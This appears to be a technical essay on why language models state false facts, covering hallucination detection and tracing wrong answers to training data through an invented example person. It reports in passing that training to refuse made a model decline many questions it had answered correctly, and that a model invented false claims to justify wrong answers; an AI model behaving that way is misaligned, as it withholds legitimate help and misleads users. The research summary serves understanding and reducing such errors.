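Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Agnes Tarrow, whose birthday isn't stored in the model's weights, and the model has generated "Agnes Tarrow was born on". The network is a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token so far. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a network recalls a fact in three steps. The early layers gather what is stored in the weights about the name. In the middle layers, attention, the operation that passes information between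 tokens, moves this information to the position from which the model generates the answer. The upper layers then pick out the requested detail.

The early layers gather very little about Tarrow, so the network spreads its probability thinly over the days of the month. The program draws one, say "19", and then draws "October" and "1887" in the same way. Later text tends to fit this date. For example, if the biography goes on to mention a dinner for her sixtieth birthday, the most probable date is 19 October 1947.

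Cheang and colleagues tested how strongly a model's wrong answers depend on the name in the prompt. They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences, then blocked attention from the name to the final position and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted. For 84% of the 8,787 wrong answers, the shift was no larger than the average for correct answers. These are mostly guesses, such as completing "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". The other 16% depended heavily on the name. For example, a model that completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago" is using a real association, because he lived there, but the answer is false.

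### Whether one mistake causes more

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) described how GPT-4 would answer a question wrongly and then add a false claim to justify its answer. In a separate session, GPT-4 could identify that claim as false, so the second error came from the wrong answer already in its context rather than from a lack of knowledge.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the effect in long answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported, and this ratio rose with model size. It rose because the error rate after a supported claim fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest of these. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives error rates after an unsupported claim of about 80% and 50%, so the larger model was more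 reliable in both situations, despite the paper's title. A 32-billion-parameter model was also more reliable than the smallest model at both the start and the end of an answer. Its error rate rose from 11% to about 28% over the answer, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to about 72%.

Other evidence suggests that early errors have little lasting effect on accuracy. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. To test whether early errors caused this, they falsified the first sentence, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model continue. In the second sentence, 91.5% of the facts were correct after a false opening and 92.0% after a true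 one. Across all the text after the first sentence, 91.2% were correct after a false opening and 90.8% after a true one. Accuracy fell further when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that long answers become less accurate mainly because the model runs out of reliably stored facts.

Both studies found that errors cluster over short distances, but they differ on how much of the decline this explains. Chakrabarti's main evidence is an intervention in which a stronger model scored every candidate token. Wherever the two models' probabilities diverged sharply, Chakrabarti lowered the probability of tokens for which the difference was far from its average. This removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. But the stronger model's probabilities determined which tokens to suppress, so some of the gain may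 have come from its greater factual accuracy.

Errors also become harder to spot as other systems build on them. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied chains of four AI agents, each working from the previous one's output. GPT-4o's ability to detect a false statement fell by 21.1 percentage points over the four stages, as raw figures that anyone could look up became part of polished conclusions. A check right after the first stage caught 75.4% of the false statements, but checking between stages made the final reports less consistent.

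### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model that has no date for Tarrow can avoid guessing one if a signal inside the network marks her name as unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2 using a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing.

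The researchers asked the model for details of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known subjects, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One feature for unknown subjects responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan". When the researchers strengthened it in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, the model declined to answer nearly every question about unknown subjects, and even one about a famous player. Strengthening a feature for known subjects made the model invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

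Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, on its Transformer Circuits Thread. When the researchers gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the assistant which sport he plays, the reply was an apology for finding no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. The assistant conversation format activates these features whatever the question, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. Features for a well-known person, such as Michael Jordan, switch them off, which allows the model to answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

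This circuit responds to how familiar a name is, but a familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them far enough made the model decline to answer. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention. If pre-training included several pages on Tarrow's dyes and none on her birthday, her name could likewise be familiar enough that the model would guess the date instead of declining.

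Anthropic's researchers caution that they found only part of the mechanism. Their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### How general the finding is

The signal for unfamiliar names starts in pre-training. Ferrando and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the base model, and the features they found also controlled refusals in the chat model. Similarly, *H-Neurons* (2025) identified neurons whose activity predicts false answers in post-trained models, and found that these neurons were already predictive in the base models and barely changed in post-training.

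*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, July 2026) tested twelve models from four families on 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. A simple classifier, or probe, read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything. It could tell real names from invented ones in every family. Its score also clearly rose with the popularity of the person or place, but only in the models with extra training on Polish text. The rank correlation was 0.28 to 0.57 in those models and at most 0.11 in the others, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.

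The models differed much more in what they did with unfamiliar names. Only Gemma 4 12B declined questions without special prompting. Brzezinka could raise Gemma's refusal rate on well-known subjects from 24% to 100%, or lower it on unknown ones from 73% to zero, by shifting the hidden state along one direction in a single layer. Qwen3-14B also registered the difference between real and invented names, but it answered every question about obscure subjects confidently, and usually wrongly. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split among the models it tested on people's names. Some often declined to answer about unfamiliar people, while others always produced a confident biography.

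Familiarity signals therefore seem to be common in language models, but whether they lead a model to say "I don't know" depends on post-training. The evidence that these signals control refusals comes from the Gemma, Llama and Claude families, mostly from small models.

### Reading the token probabilities

The cheapest detection method uses the probabilities that the model calculates anyway. The entropy of the next token is

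H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. If the network spreads its probability evenly over the 31 possible days after "October", the entropy is 3.43 nats. If it gives one day a probability of 0.97 and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.24. The developer flags an answer when the entropy at an important token exceeds a threshold. This adds almost no computation, but some companies don't let outsiders see the probabilities.

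Researchers compare detectors by their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested token entropy as a detector on two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It scored 0.94 and 0.84 on short trivia questions, but only 0.74 and 0.71 on names, dates and other details in long answers.

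Token entropy measures uncertainty about wording as well as about the fact, and a long answer can word the same fact in many ways. The rise in entropy is also brief. Chakrabarti found that a model's entropy jumped at the first false claim and halved within one token, while its disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. By the time the biography mentions Tarrow's birthday dinner, the model may give "19 October" a high probability.

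### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

Repeated sampling removes the problem of wording. The developer asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups answers that mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced a score for this in 2023, called semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If ten attempts to give Tarrow's date of birth produce six different dates, the answers form six groups. "October 19, 1887" and "She was born on 19 October 1887" belong to the same group because they give the same date.

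| Date | Answers | Share, p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 1887 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 9 October 1887 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 12 October 1887 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 3 November 1887 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 27 September 1888 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 19 October 1889 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 1.61. It would be zero if all ten answers gave the same date, even in different words, and 2.30 if they gave ten different dates. The true date, 9 October, appears twice in this example, but a wrong date appears more often, so a developer who took the most common answer would get it wrong.

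The answers need to be grouped carefully. A common method treats two answers as equivalent if a language model judges that each implies the other. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) instead converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups the lists that lie close together. This could easily put an answer giving 9 October in the same group as one giving 19 October, because the two sentences are nearly identical. Pesaranghader and Li also warn that too much randomness in sampling inflates the score and too little hides real uncertainty.

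Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, plus the compute for comparing them. An answer with many facts takes far more, since the developer has to split it into single facts and sample each one separately. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy scored 0.91 and 0.81 on trivia, slightly worse than token entropy, which takes much less compute, and 0.72 and 0.71 on long answers. Semantic entropy also gives less warning of errors that follow from other errors. Chakrabarti found it was 28% to 34% lower on false claims directly after another false claim than on the first false claim in a series, and there were nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims as first ones.

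### Asking the model how confident it is

Another method is to ask the model, after it answers, how confident it is from 0 to 1 that its statement is correct. In a variant called P(True), the developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. Either version takes one short extra query, and the first works on closed models.

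A stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. To check this, the developer needs questions with known answers, and sorts the model's responses into bins by stated confidence. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 for 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.6 for 40 answers, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first group is 0.75, which is 0.15 below the stated confidence, while accuracy in the second group matches the stated confidence. The first group makes up 60% of the answers, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. Pesaranghader and Li recommend this measure for finding models that are confidently wrong. It can show that the model is right only 75% of the time when it states 0.9, but not which 15 of those 60 answers are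 wrong.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared P(True) with semantic entropy on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. P(True) was less accurate at detecting errors that varied between samples, as ordinary guesses do, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for semantic entropy.

### Probes on the hidden states

Obeso and colleagues built probes that estimate from the hidden state whether the current token belongs to an invented detail. They had models write long, detailed answers on subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for every name, date and citation in those answers and labelled each one as supported or not. The researchers trained the probes to predict these labels from a layer near the end of the network. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned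 weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Each name or date gets the highest score among its tokens.

The labelling is expensive, but a finished probe adds almost no computation and can flag a date as the model generates it. On long answers, the simple probes scored 0.85 and 0.87 in the two Llama models. Adding small trainable adapters to the network raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.90, but adapters can also change what the model writes.

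These scores are still too low for a system that has to act on single answers. The best version of the probe caught 72% of the invented details when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of the genuine ones. In a text with 90 genuine details and ten invented ones, it would catch about seven invented details but also flag nine genuine ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false. Obeso and colleagues also made a model stop and answer "I don't know" whenever a score passed a threshold. To reduce false answers meaningfully, they had to give up about half of the correct ones.

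The labels contain errors. When the researchers planted known mistakes in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The probes are also less suited to detecting false links between two real things, such as a chemist and a university where she never worked, because neither name is invented.

Probes often lose accuracy on material unlike their training data. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers also worked well on trivia. Brzezinka tested probes on both a new language and new names, switching the questions between Polish and English. The probes kept 98% to 100% of their AUROC in the Polish Bielik models, but only 74% to 93% in two Gemma 4 models. A probe may still work on text from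 a different model. When Obeso and colleagues used one model's probe on another model's answers, AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04.

A developer can also run a probe before the answer begins, as Brzezinka did, and have the system search the web or decline whenever the probe flags a name as unfamiliar. This saves the computation needed to generate a bad answer, but methods that examine the finished answer predicted errors better on average.

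### Errors that come back the same every time

If the model learned the misprint in Tarrow's obituary from several pages that repeat it, all ten samples may give 6 October 1887. Semantic entropy is then zero, the same as for a fact the model has learned correctly.

Tan and colleagues measured how well detectors handle such cases. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer, and inconsistent otherwise. As models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. So sampling misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make. The table gives the AUROC of each method for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions.

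| Method | Extra cost per answer | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Almost none | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | One short query | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | Many samples | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on trivia | Almost none | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on science questions | Almost none | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probes on two models, trained on trivia | One pass through a second model | 0.95 | 0.85 |

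Among methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but it was close to chance on self-consistent ones. In the other models, it often did worse than chance on self-consistent errors. Probes lost less accuracy on these errors, though they lost more when their training questions came from a different subject.

Even probes struggle to detect a false answer based on a strong association, because its hidden states look almost like those of a true fact being recalled, and the probe mostly detects whether recall took place. Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes on wrong answers that depended on the subject's name and on guesses that didn't. In Llama 3, the best probe scored 0.93 on the guesses but only 0.69 on the name-dependent errors, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. Token probability scored 0.86 and 0.49 respectively. Name-dependent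 errors were also more common for famous subjects, making up about 29% of the wrong answers about the most popular group and 1% of those about the least popular.

Training a model to decline has the same weakness. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 1,000 guesses paired with refusals. It then declined 82% of new questions on which it had guessed, but also 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. When they trained it on name-dependent errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a similar result from controlled experiments with misleading correlations in the training data. Models often made the resulting errors confidently, and neither increasing model size nor training models to refuse removed the errors.

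Neither Tan et al. nor Cheang et al. traced the errors to the training text, but the mechanisms suggest what each cause would look like for Tarrow.

| What went wrong with Tarrow's date | Ten sampled answers | What would probably reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Several pages repeated a false date | 6 October nearly every time | A birth record |
| The text gave the date once or never | Scattered dates | Token probability, semantic entropy or a probe |
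| The network stored the date too coarsely | Mostly days in the autumn of 1887 | Semantic entropy, unless one wrong date dominates |
| The question did not bring the date out | Scattered dates, or one with a strong association | Semantic entropy if they scatter; otherwise thinking, or the original passage |

In the third case, the model can assign most of the probability to one wrong date even if its training data contains no false text. This is consistent with Guo and Li's theorem about falsehoods to which a model assigns the same confidence as facts.

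A second model can catch some self-consistent errors, because different models often make different ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined its score with that of the probe on the original model. This improved the detection of self-consistent errors in all four models, and larger second models from a different family seemed to help most. A second model would probably help less with Tarrow's misprint, because developers train on much the same web pages and both models may have learned the same wrong date.

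A check against outside sources doesn't depend on what any model has stored. Zhao and colleagues' checker splits an answer into single facts, compares each with a Wikipedia page, and runs a Google search for any that the page doesn't support. Its verdicts matched those of human judges on 89.3% of facts, and each answer took about seven minutes and cost about seven cents to check. An older checker, SAFE, matched the judges on 84.5%, and took 29 minutes and cost 49 cents per answer. Both are too slow to run while a user waits, and both would probably mark Tarrow's misprinted date as correct, because the pages that copied it support it.

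## Tracing a wrong answer back to its cause

An auditor who has checked Agnes Tarrow's birth record knows that the assistant gave a wrong date, but not why. The tests that distinguish the possible causes range from repeating a question to retraining the model, so it makes sense to start with the easiest ones.

Before starting, the auditor should turn off web search and clear any documents from the prompt, because a wrong answer can come from those sources instead of the model's weights. In November 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers. Tian and Rizoiu note that these answers came from misleading web pages, so the problem was the choice of sources, and testing a model's weights would not have explained it.

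### The order of the tests

The auditor first asks the question about ten times in each of several wordings, and also asks it in reverse. Varied answers suggest a guess, while a recurring wrong answer suggests that the model learned it. However, sampling settings can hide variation. Many programs use nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. Badhe and colleagues point out that the right token for a rare fact is often among those discarded. If "6" has a probability of 0.92 and "9" has 0.05, the program keeps only "6" and prints it every time. The auditor should turn off this cut-off if the service allows it.

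Next, the auditor supplies the original passage up to the missing fact. If the model completes it correctly, the fact is in the weights, but the model failed to recall it when asked the question. The same test works for a suspected falsehood. If the model completes the obituary with 6 October, it has probably learned the misprint.

The auditor then searches the training text for the wrong claim, the right one, and anything that contradicts either, and counts the independent sources that support each claim.

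The last method is to compare versions of the model that differ in only one respect. A larger model trained on the same text shows whether the original was too small to store the fact, and the full-precision version shows whether quantization removed it. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, show when the error appeared. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* compares public checkpoints of the OLMo 2 models and traces a harmful behaviour to one stage of post-training.

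If the base model gives the right date and the finished assistant doesn't, the error arose after pre-training, possibly from the model's own output. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tested models on false statements the models had generated during post-training, some in responses that still ended with the right answer.

| What the auditor observes | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy that fits |
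|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer in most wordings, and pages that state it | False training text | Correct those pages and retrain from an earlier checkpoint | Correct the pages; give reliable sources more weight |
| Scattered answers, even with the original passage; few or no pages state the fact | The fact is too rare | Continue training on varied passages that state it | More such passages; web search; "I don't know" |
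| The same wrong answer, which no page states but which the model often gives to similar questions | A common answer displaces the rare one | Count how often the text gives that answer to this kind of question | Training that contrasts the two answers; putting the fact in the prompt |
| Scattered or nearly right answers, although many pages state the fact | Too little room in the weights | A larger model trained on the same text gets it right | A larger model; an outside database |
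| Right at full precision, wrong after compression | Quantization | Repeat the comparison on other rare facts | More bits per weight |
| Right with the original passage or with thinking, wrong otherwise | Recall failure | Ask direct and reverse questions, with thinking off and on | Thinking; pre-training text that varies the wording and order |
| Right in the base model, wrong in the assistant | Post-training | Test the checkpoints between the stages | Change the post-training examples or grading |

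### Searching trillions of words

Exact search over a training corpus relies on a sorted list of every position in the text. The positions are ordered alphabetically by the text that runs from each one to the end of the corpus, so all occurrences of "Agnes Tarrow" lie in one block. A program can find the block by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions. The length of the block is the number of occurrences.

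The sorted list is normally several times the size of the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed it to 44% of the text's size. They indexed 45.6 terabytes of public text, including three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025, and put a search page online. Counting the occurrences of a very short string takes less than half a second, but a string of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds.

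OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer instead of a search phrase. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for the OLMo models, whose complete training text is public. For each position in the answer, the program finds the longest string starting there that occurs word for word in the training text. It keeps the rarest strings, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each. Then it merges overlapping strings and ranks the documents by BM25, a standard score that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents and takes about 4.5 seconds.

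Merging strings can lead OLMoTrace to highlight a sentence that no document contains. Suppose one page contains "Agnes Tarrow was born on", and a page about somebody else contains "was born on 6 October 1887". OLMoTrace could merge the two strings and highlight "Agnes Tarrow was born on 6 October 1887". *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a variant, SimpleTrace, that merges two strings only if the combined string also occurs in the corpus.

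Exact search also misses rewordings. When *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables, each new name broke the matching string, and for longer passages the true source no longer came first. An auditor looking for Tarrow's misprint should therefore search for "Tarrow" alone and read the results, since the date could be written "October 6, 1887" or "6.10.87". A match is only a lead, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it.

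### Estimating a document's influence

Training-data attribution tries to measure how much a document changed an answer. In principle, one would remove the document, train the model again and see how much less probable the answer became. Nobody can do that for billions of documents, so influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Each g is a gradient, which lists how much the loss on that text would change if each weight rose slightly. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on the document also makes the answer more probable. H is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Gradient similarity is a method that leaves out H and takes less computation.

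In a made-up example, a network has two weights and three gradients: (0.6, 0.8) for the answer, (0.8, 0.6) for the parish newsletter and (0.8, −0.6) for a recipe. Gradient similarity multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 0.96 for the newsletter and zero for the recipe. If the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight, correcting for curvature divides the first product by four. The scores become 0.60 for the newsletter and −0.36 for the recipe, so the recipe is now estimated to make the answer less likely.

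For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 8 billion rows and columns, so every practical method approximates it. Anthropic's *Studying large language model generalization with influence functions* (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, though only for small parts of their training text. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues scored 5 million documents for 80 questions on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They note that ranking the full training text for a single question would take about as much computation as pre-training.

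The largest complete search is in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024). Its method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient once and stores it for all later questions. The search covered all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's training text, and the stored gradients filled 87 terabytes. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on nearly a hundred times as much text. A newer method, *STRIDE* (2026), scored a pre-training set of 18 billion tokens in 9.9 hours, but for a model with only 1.38 billion parameters.

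### Influential passages often don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, which doesn't use the model. For about 5,400 facts, each method picked ten passages per fact from the training text. BM25 found at least one passage stating the fact 84.5% of the time, and TrackStar 51.5%. The researchers then trained the model for one more step on each passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, and BM25's by 0.83%. So the passages that stated the fact were often not the ones that raised this probability most.

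Some influential passages give the model a general expectation about the answer. When completing a sentence about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly gave "Addis Ababa", and the most influential passage was about a professor in California whose first name is Alemayehu. The name alone may have been enough to suggest Ethiopia.

The researchers also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, the ten most influential passages included one that supported the model's answer, and many of those answers were acceptable. For example, the answer key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model answered "actor". Most of the other influential passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that this model's errors were more often guesses than falsehoods copied from its training text.

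Later studies tested attribution on facts whose source the researchers controlled. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that supported certain facts. It then ran influence functions on the facts a model learned only when those sentences were present. Of the ten most influential sentences, on average just 19% mentioned both names in the fact (such as Paris and France), and 66% mentioned only one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored highly partly because the method gives more weight to a name in a very short text.

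Widely copied statements are especially hard to trace. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and varied the number of documents that stated each one. As that number rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents recovered by TRAK, an established method, fell from about 90% to below 10%. The share recovered by EK-FAC, another established method, fell from 70% to 45%.

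One reason is that under the ordinary loss, −log p, the tokens that state a well-learned fact add almost nothing to the score. The gradient of this loss equals (1 − p) times the gradient of an alternative loss, −log(p/(1 − p)), so a token with a probability of 0.99 contributes a hundredth of what it would under the alternative. Averaging over the whole document dilutes these tokens further. Using the alternative loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points. Researchers have yet to show the same gain for facts from ordinary pre-training.

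Copies also make the influence of a single document less meaningful. If four pages misprint a date as 6 October and one correctly gives 9 October, a network that matches these frequencies gives the misprint a probability of 80%. Removing one false page lowers this only to 75%, but removing all four lowers it to zero. An auditor who scores each page separately could conclude that none of them matters much.

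Bigger models may rely more on passages that state the fact, which Chang and colleagues found in models with up to 8 billion parameters. But Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with their smaller model and only 30% with their larger one. They searched a sample of the training text, which probably left out some relevant documents.

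For now, keyword search is the better way to find a false statement, and attribution is more useful for explaining a wrong answer that no page states. Neither proves a cause, so a developer who wants proof has to change the documents and train again. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this without starting from scratch. The developer goes back to a checkpoint, edits the matching documents in the next batch of text, repeats that part of the training and compares the two results.

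Even this test can give unclear results. Nadkarni and colleagues found that the documents they matched to a fact did not fully explain how the model learned it. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The removal also corrected some answers, because a model that had never read about Warsaw no longer confused it with Prague.

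### Case one: Tarrow's birthday

All the figures in this case are invented. The auditor asks for Tarrow's date of birth 30 times, using three wordings. The model answers 6 October 1887 25 times, 9 October four times and 19 October once. It produces 6 October in all eight attempts when given the opening of the obituary, and 9 October in three of eight when given the notice in the parish newsletter. Three is too few to count the true date as encoded, but far more than guessing would produce.

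A search for "Tarrow" under several spellings finds 14 documents, five of which give a birth date. The obituary and the three genealogy sites give 6 October, and the newsletter gives 9 October. The misprint therefore appears in 80% of the documents that give a date, close to the 83% of the model's answers that contain it. The model rarely gives 6 October for other chemists, so this is not a default answer. A smaller model trained on the same text produces scattered dates, while a larger one gives 6 October in 29 of 30 answers. The error is more consistent in the larger model, which points to the first row of the table.

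If the developer deletes the four false pages, only one statement of Tarrow's birthday remains, and the model would probably start guessing. Correcting the date on those pages instead gives the text five statements of the true date in different wordings. Five is still very few, so the assistant should also be able to look Tarrow up.

### Case two: the arson arrests

The second case is the false claim about arson arrests in Australia, with real figures from Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment. Models trained on the Facebook posts made the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers in the three training runs. These 15 answers agree in what they claim about the arrests, but they give different numbers of arrests. An auditor who grouped them by number would see little agreement and suspect that the error came from a rare fact.

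Searching for the source has the same pitfall. One post contained "183 arsonists were arrested" and another contained "made over 180 arrests for arson", so an exact search for either phrase misses the other. Searching for "arson" near "arrest" finds both.

When the models were trained on neutral text instead of the posts, the claim almost disappeared. This confirms that the arson story came from the posts, but the posts don't fully explain the wrong figures, which also appeared after neutral training. After training on corrected versions of the posts, the models got 48 of 96 decisions based on the number of people charged wrong, compared with 68 after neutral training, so correcting the text again helped more than leaving it out.

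Both cases fit more than one row of the table. Badhe and colleagues describe failures on rare facts as compound, with losses at every stage from pre-training to sampling the answer. Removing one cause may expose another, so the auditor should start again with the repeated questions after each remedy.

### When the model is closed

An auditor can repeat the question and supply the original passage with any model, because both tests need only the model's output. For the search, the auditor can use public text as a stand-in for the training data, such as the collection that Xu and colleagues indexed. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) built a smaller index of 3.5 terabytes for this purpose, from papers, news, fiction and Reddit posts written up to 2022. Counts from public text are informative because Kandpal and colleagues found that facts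 that are rare in one web collection are usually rare in others. A count of zero is weak evidence that the training data lacked the fact, because the developer may have licensed books or archives that no public index contains.

Dates can also help. If a false claim first appeared in 2019, a model whose training text ends in 2018 can't have learned it from that text. Comparing large and small models provides weaker evidence for a company's models than for open ones, because the company may have trained them on different text. The auditor can also ask the model how common a statement is. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) found that models were less likely to judge a statement false if they rated it as frequent, but such a rating is a model's output and can't replace an actual count.

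Without the weights or the training text, an auditor often can't tell whether the model got a fact wrong because it was too rare in training or because the network stored it too coarsely. This hardly matters to a user, because including the birth record in the prompt helps in both cases.

### Checking a correction

After correcting the text and retraining the model, a developer should ask the original question again and also ask one that assumes the error is true. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found that Minerva-7B could correct a falsehood when a prompt invited it to, but accepted the falsehood when the prompt assumed it. For Tarrow, the developer should ask when she was born, and also how her colleagues celebrated her birthday on 6 October.

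Comparing probabilities isn't enough either. In some of Tian and Rizoiu's runs, models assigned the true capital a higher probability than the false one but still gave the false one in their written answers.

The next thing to test is decisions that depend on the fact, such as whether Tarrow belongs in a list of people born on 9 October. In the capital-city experiment where false statements had replaced all the true ones, correction restored the direct answers but not the decisions. To find out whether the correction was responsible, Tian and Rizoiu compared it with the same amount of further training on other text. They did this for models with a history of false training and for truthful ones:

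effect = (corrected − other text, after false training) − (corrected − other text, after truthful training)

Each term is the percentage of games won. The effect was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points in three runs, so the correction did far more damage to the models that had learned the falsehoods.

Side effects can also appear in unrelated subjects. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false capitals, its MMLU score in anatomy fell by 10.4 points, more than twice the overall drop. Here too, a developer needs to compare the model with a copy trained on true statements before blaming such a loss on the false statements or on their correction. For Tarrow, the developer should also check the birthdays of her relatives and of other Leeds chemists, because changing hers could easily disturb them.
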